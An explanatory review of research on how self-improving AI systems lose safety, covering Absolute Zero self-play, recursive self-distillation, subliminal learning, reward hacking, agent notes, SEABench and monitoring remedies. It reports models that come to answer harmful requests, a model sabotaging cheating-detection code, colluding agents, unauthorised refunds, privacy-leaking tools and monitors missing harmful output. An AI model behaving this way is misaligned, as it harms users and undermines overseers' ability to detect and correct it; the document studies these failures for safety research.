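Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested four models trained with Absolute Zero, the self-play method based on Python programs. They compared each one with the model it started from. Three of their benchmarks mainly contain harmful requests in ordinary language, while RedCode-Gen asks for malicious code. The table gives percentages before and after self-play, and higher is safer:

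| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

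Some of these drops are small. The fall from 64.0% to 59.5% on HarmBench, for example, is a difference of 18 out of 400 requests and could be chance. But all 14 scores fell. In a separate run, the researchers trained the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them every 10. The safe rate drifted down over the whole run, so a single bad batch of data probably wasn't the cause.

The scores are hard to interpret because all four starting models were base models, which had not gone through the post-training that normally teaches refusals. A base model's muddled answer may count as safe because it is useless. If self-play teaches the model to give complete answers, its safe rate can fall even if it refuses just as often. RedCode-Gen is better evidence because it counts explicit refusals, which almost disappeared. Safety also fell in AgentGen, an agent system that started from a 70-billion-parameter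 Llama model that had already been through post-training.

SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks, completed 39.5% of unsafe tasks before this practice and 55.3% afterwards. Here too, the increase may be partly because the agent got better at tasks of every kind, since its success on ordinary tasks in one code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5% over the same period. However, the trained agent also carried out some harmful instructions that the original had refused.

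To find out why practice on programs affects refusals, Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that the 7B coder model had written and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then fine-tuned the original model on the correct solutions, without reinforcement learning. Its safe rate on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.25%, whereas self-play had lowered it only to 63.5%.

The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure is the main cause, but their experiment changed the training method, not just that pressure. Copying solutions may change the parameters more than reinforcement learning does. The result does show that a model can become less safe without harmful text or a faulty reward. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

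Absolute Zero reported a more dramatic warning sign, which it called an "uh-oh moment". While designing a program, its Llama model wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. One passage is very little evidence, especially from a model that was told to write difficult problems and had been trained on plenty of fiction about boastful machines. To link the remark to self-play, researchers would need to know how often the original Llama model wrote such things. They would also need to know whether the remark affected what the model did.

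### Safe answers that lead to unsafe ones

The largest changes come from recursive self-distillation, in which the updated model becomes the teacher for the next round. Abdel Sadek and colleagues started with 20 harmful requests that two models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, refused or answered safely. The version with the largest effect works like this:

1. The model receives a request together with a harmless cue, the word "Excellent", and writes an answer. At first the answer is safe.
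2. One training step makes the model more likely to write that answer without the cue.
3. The updated model receives the next request, again with the cue.

After 80 such updates for Phi-4 and 120 for Qwen3, both models answered nearly all the requests in SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful questions that did not include the 20 used in training. The researchers call this progressive misalignment. They also tried other training requests with the same method and cue:

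| Requests used in training | Phi-4, compliance | Qwen3, compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 31% |
| 20 harmful | 94% | 97% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless | 90% | 72% |
| Harmless, chosen to raise compliance | 70% | 83% |
| Harmless, chosen to avoid raising it | 55% | 28% |

In a second version, only the teacher is given the cue, and the model writes its answer without it. Compliance then reached 47–57% with the cue "Excellent". The cue "I like Owls", which is unrelated to the requests, also raised compliance, to 73% for Qwen3 in the second version and to as much as 89% for Phi-4.

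In control experiments, ordinary fine-tuning on the original 20 safe answers slightly lowered compliance. Repeated distillation from a fixed teacher did not raise it either, so the increase seems to depend on the recursion. With the cue "Do not help with my request", the models stayed about as safe as before or became safer.

A small effect can become large if the teacher changes along with the model. Suppose the cue raises the odds of a harmful answer by 10%, and each update makes the model behave without the cue as it previously did with it. The cue then raises the new odds by another 10%. A model that starts with a 1% chance of a harmful answer reaches 31% after 40 updates and 95% after 80. With a fixed teacher, the chance would stop at about 1.1%.

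This cannot be the whole explanation, because the harmless cues initially lowered compliance or left it about the same. The researchers found that the updated model differed from the original mostly in the first few tokens of its answers. They hypothesize that the cue at first changes only the tone of a refusal, but that if this makes the model less likely to open with "I'm sorry", it may eventually begin in a way that leads to a full answer.

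They also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a smaller Qwen model playing a friendly user. When the user said before each answer how it liked things explained, Qwen3's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64%. When the user instead reacted after each answer, compliance rose to as much as 55%, even though the user praised the initial refusals. The instructions for these reactions allowed only positive feedback, so the user would also have praised any later harmful answers. A real user who objected to those answers might have stopped the drift.

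The evidence on harmless requests conflicts. In preliminary tests, training on random harmless requests did not make the models less safe. The researchers then searched for harmless requests that would, by calculating how much a training step on each one would favour harmful answers. This calculation required a set of harmful requests and an already misaligned model, so an ordinary developer would be unlikely to collect such data by accident. But Phi-4's compliance also doubled when it trained on the 20 harmless requests that this method ranked as least dangerous. Random harmless requests may therefore be less safe for Phi-4 than the preliminary tests suggest.

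The highest figures probably overstate the harm. From each run, the researchers chose the saved version that performed worst on a separate set of harmful questions, after excluding versions that produced too much nonsense. The SORRY-Bench judge, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, classifies responses only by whether they comply, while another benchmark, StrongREJECT, scores how harmful they are. When Qwen3 was trained only on selected harmless requests, it complied with 83% of SORRY-Bench requests but scored 24% on StrongREJECT. Qwen3 was also the StrongREJECT judge, so it graded altered versions of itself.

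Larger models were generally more affected. Of the six Qwen3 models tested, the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while compliance on SORRY-Bench rose by 66 percentage points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 64 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. These two rises may be similar because compliance cannot exceed 100%. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to cues in their prompts and so pass on more through self-distillation. They have not tested the much larger models that companies deploy.

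### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even data that has nothing to do with harmful requests can pass on a trait from the model that wrote it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and found it in OpenAI models and a Qwen model.

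The trait passes most readily when teacher and student start from the same model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the teacher acquired a trait when its parameters changed by δ, and that the student still has the original parameters. For an unrelated input, let g be the gradient, which measures how each parameter affects the output. The two models' outputs differ by about g·δ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η(g·δ)g, and the overlap between this movement and δ is

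δ · η(g·δ)g = η(g·δ)² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so a small step cannot move the student away from the trait. For example, if δ is (2, 0), only the first parameter carries the trait. With η = 1, training on a number sequence whose gradient is (0.1, 1) moves the student by (0.02, 0.2). Most of this change is in the second parameter, but the first also moves slightly towards the trait. Over many sequences, the changes to the second parameter may cancel out while those to the first add up. In a student with a different starting point, the first parameter would do something different, so changing it would not pass on the trait.

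Self-generated data usually meets this condition, because the model being trained or an earlier version of it wrote the data. Unwanted behavior could therefore pass from one round of training to the next without being visible in the data.

It is uncertain how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. LoRA cannot explain progressive misalignment, since Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained all the parameters. They also did not start with an unsafe teacher, whereas subliminal learning requires a teacher that already has the trait.

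### When cheating spreads

In reinforcement learning, a model can learn a bad habit by being rewarded for it, as Cursor's Composer did when it learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) found that such habits can lead to worse ones. The researchers gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. After learning to cheat, the model also misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as sabotaging code meant to detect cheating.

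Safety training on ordinary chats made the model behave well in chats, but some of the misconduct remained when it worked as an agent. The researchers largely prevented cheating from leading to other misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, although the model still cheated. Similarly, in the insecure-code experiments, the harm spread only when nobody had asked for insecure code. In both cases, what the model learned seems to depend on whether its behaviour broke a rule. Because the documents made cheating more likely, the study does not show how often the problem would arise without them.

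### Agents that change without training

An agent can become less safe by using its own notes, even if its weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues tested SE-Agent, a coding agent built on a Qwen3 model with 480 billion parameters. It worked on 50 software problems for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies that had helped. With these notes in its prompt, it solved 60% of the problems instead of 46%, but its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate of successful attacks rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because in the remaining 25% of cases the agent neither refused nor produced a response that counted as a success.

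The notes may have changed the agent's behaviour simply because they filled its prompt with advice about writing code. A comparison with human-written coding advice of the same length would show whether it mattered that the notes came from the agent's own experience.

Records of past ratings can also mislead an agent. In another experiment, Shao and colleagues gave agents working in sales, customer service, medicine and finance made-up histories in which one kind of action had earned the best ratings. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, one agent issued a refund because refunds had earned high ratings before. In one run of 40 such cases, GPT-5 made the fewest unsafe choices, with 14, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most, with 39. Without the histories, no model made any unsafe choices. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these numbers do not estimate how often agents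 would go wrong in ordinary work.

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, instead let agents build up their own history. They trained versions of Qwen3-4B to use a programming tool on mathematics problems. One version used GRPO, and the other used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents then solved easy problems, with each result added to the prompt, before they attempted hard ones:

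| Model | Tool use at first | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| With DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| With GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |

Using the tool deducted 0.7 units per problem, and reasoning without it deducted 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If the agent can solve an easy problem either way, it is right to skip the tool, because it then nets 1.0 units instead of 0.5. On a hard problem, using the tool is worth the larger deduction if it raises the chance of success by more than 10 percentage points. The agents mistakenly carried the habit of skipping the tool over from easy problems to hard ones. This is a mild stand-in for misalignment, since not using a tool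 harms nobody.

Han and colleagues also had eight copies of Qwen3-8B play a game in which collusion succeeded if enough of them took part. When four were enough, GRPO training initially cut the collusion rate from 76.8% to 35.7%. But more agents joined in after they saw collusion succeed, and in one game the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to eight. When success required six or eight colluders, early failures led the agents to collude less. In a bargaining game, agents trained with DPO kept to their assigned roles through six rounds. Experience can therefore reinforce or erode good behaviour, depending on what succeeds.

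*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic case, a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. After ordinary tasks, the assistant could rewrite its instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback. The researchers then stopped the updates and tested it on new tasks alongside a copy that had never updated. In one case, the assistant had written a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have removed them by default.

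Across three recent models, the updated agents completed 47.2% of the new tasks, compared with 35.7% for the copies. They also failed the safety test in 316 of 720 cases. The copies had no failures because the researchers had searched for tasks on which only the updated agent would fail. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, updated agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the copies 833 times (24%), including 242 cases in which only the copy failed. The gap of 8 percentage points is a better guide to the effect than the 316 failures, but it is probably still too high because the search favoured failures by the updated agents.

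How a system combines a model's answers can also make the system less safe. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that rearranges the steps in a model's work, to improve a Qwen model's coding. The coding score rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow wrote three drafts and chose one of them, sometimes picking a more detailed and more harmful draft. Choosing among drafts can lower the system's refusal rate even if the model's own rate doesn't change. If the drafts were independent and the workflow chose a refusal only when all three drafts were refusals, the system would refuse 0.363³ ≈ 5% of the time.

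### Is this just forgetting?

Some of these results may be ordinary forgetting. When a model trains on one kind of task, the updates also change parameters that support other behaviour, and nothing in the new data corrects the damage. SEAL forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones, and SIMA 2 lost some mathematical ability as it learned to play games. Similarly, a model that trains only on Python programs may lose its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

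The Absolute Zero results fit this explanation well. The training data contained no harmful text, safety declined gradually, and ordinary fine-tuning on the same kind of data caused an even larger drop. Forgetting can also happen without self-generated data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless instructions weakened refusals. Shao and colleagues did not train the same models on human-written coding problems for comparison, so their results do not show that self-generated problems are worse for safety.

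Progressive misalignment is harder to explain as general forgetting. The models became far more compliant, but their scores on school mathematics and instruction following did not fall. They also began by training on their own refusals, and fine-tuning on those alone made them slightly safer. A narrower kind of forgetting is still possible. If refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, a small change to the model could remove it without affecting arithmetic.

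The weights never changed in SE-Agent, the assistants in *SEABench* or the agents in *Alignment Tipping Process*, so forgetting cannot explain the changes in their behavior. The model can still refuse, but the notes and past results in its prompt make refusal less likely.

### Which remedies work?

If a model has forgotten how to refuse, developers can teach it again. Shao and colleagues used DPO with 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers to retrain the 7B general Qwen2.5 model after self-play. They also tried two changes to instructions. One told SE-Agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, and the other told AFlow's workflow to avoid unsafe drafts:

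| Remedy | Measure | Original | After self-improvement | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | HarmBench, safe | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Notes as references only | RedCode-Gen, refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Safety instruction for choosing drafts | RedCode-Gen, refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Safety training recovered almost three-quarters of the loss, and the remaining gap is only five of 400 requests. But of the four models, this one had lost the least on HarmBench, so the test was easy. The training also used an existing safety dataset, which brought back some of the outside data that self-play was meant to replace. A developer who repeats the safety training after every round should also test the model as an agent, since Anthropic's model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved elsewhere.

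Changing the instructions restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. The change for SE-Agent did not appear to hurt its coding performance, since the agent still solved 60% of the problems. Deleting the notes would remove their influence completely, but the agent would also lose what it had learned from them.

Filtering the data is less promising. A filter for harmful content would have found nothing to remove from Absolute Zero's coding problems or the number sequences in the cat experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used their scores for harmless requests as a filter, keeping the 20 requests that seemed least likely to make a model unsafe. Qwen3 became slightly safer, but Phi-4's compliance still rose from 26% to 55%.

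Because safety problems are so hard to spot in the data, developers need to test the model itself after each round of training. Tests of ability are not enough, since the models in the self-distillation experiment kept their mathematics scores while their refusals disappeared. Shao and colleagues recommend saving earlier versions, testing each update for safety before it goes live, and returning to an earlier version if the update fails. They did not measure how well this works.

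Das and colleagues instead monitored the written reasoning of Kimi K2.5, one of the models behind their assistant. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful responses should be much rarer. If 1% of 10,000 responses were harmful, the same error rates would give about 71 correct warnings and 964 false alarms. The monitor stopped only 54.8% of harmful responses from agents that had rewritten their tools, compared with about 90% from agents that had changed their instructions or memory. A faulty tool can expose private data even when nothing in the agent's reasoning looks wrong.
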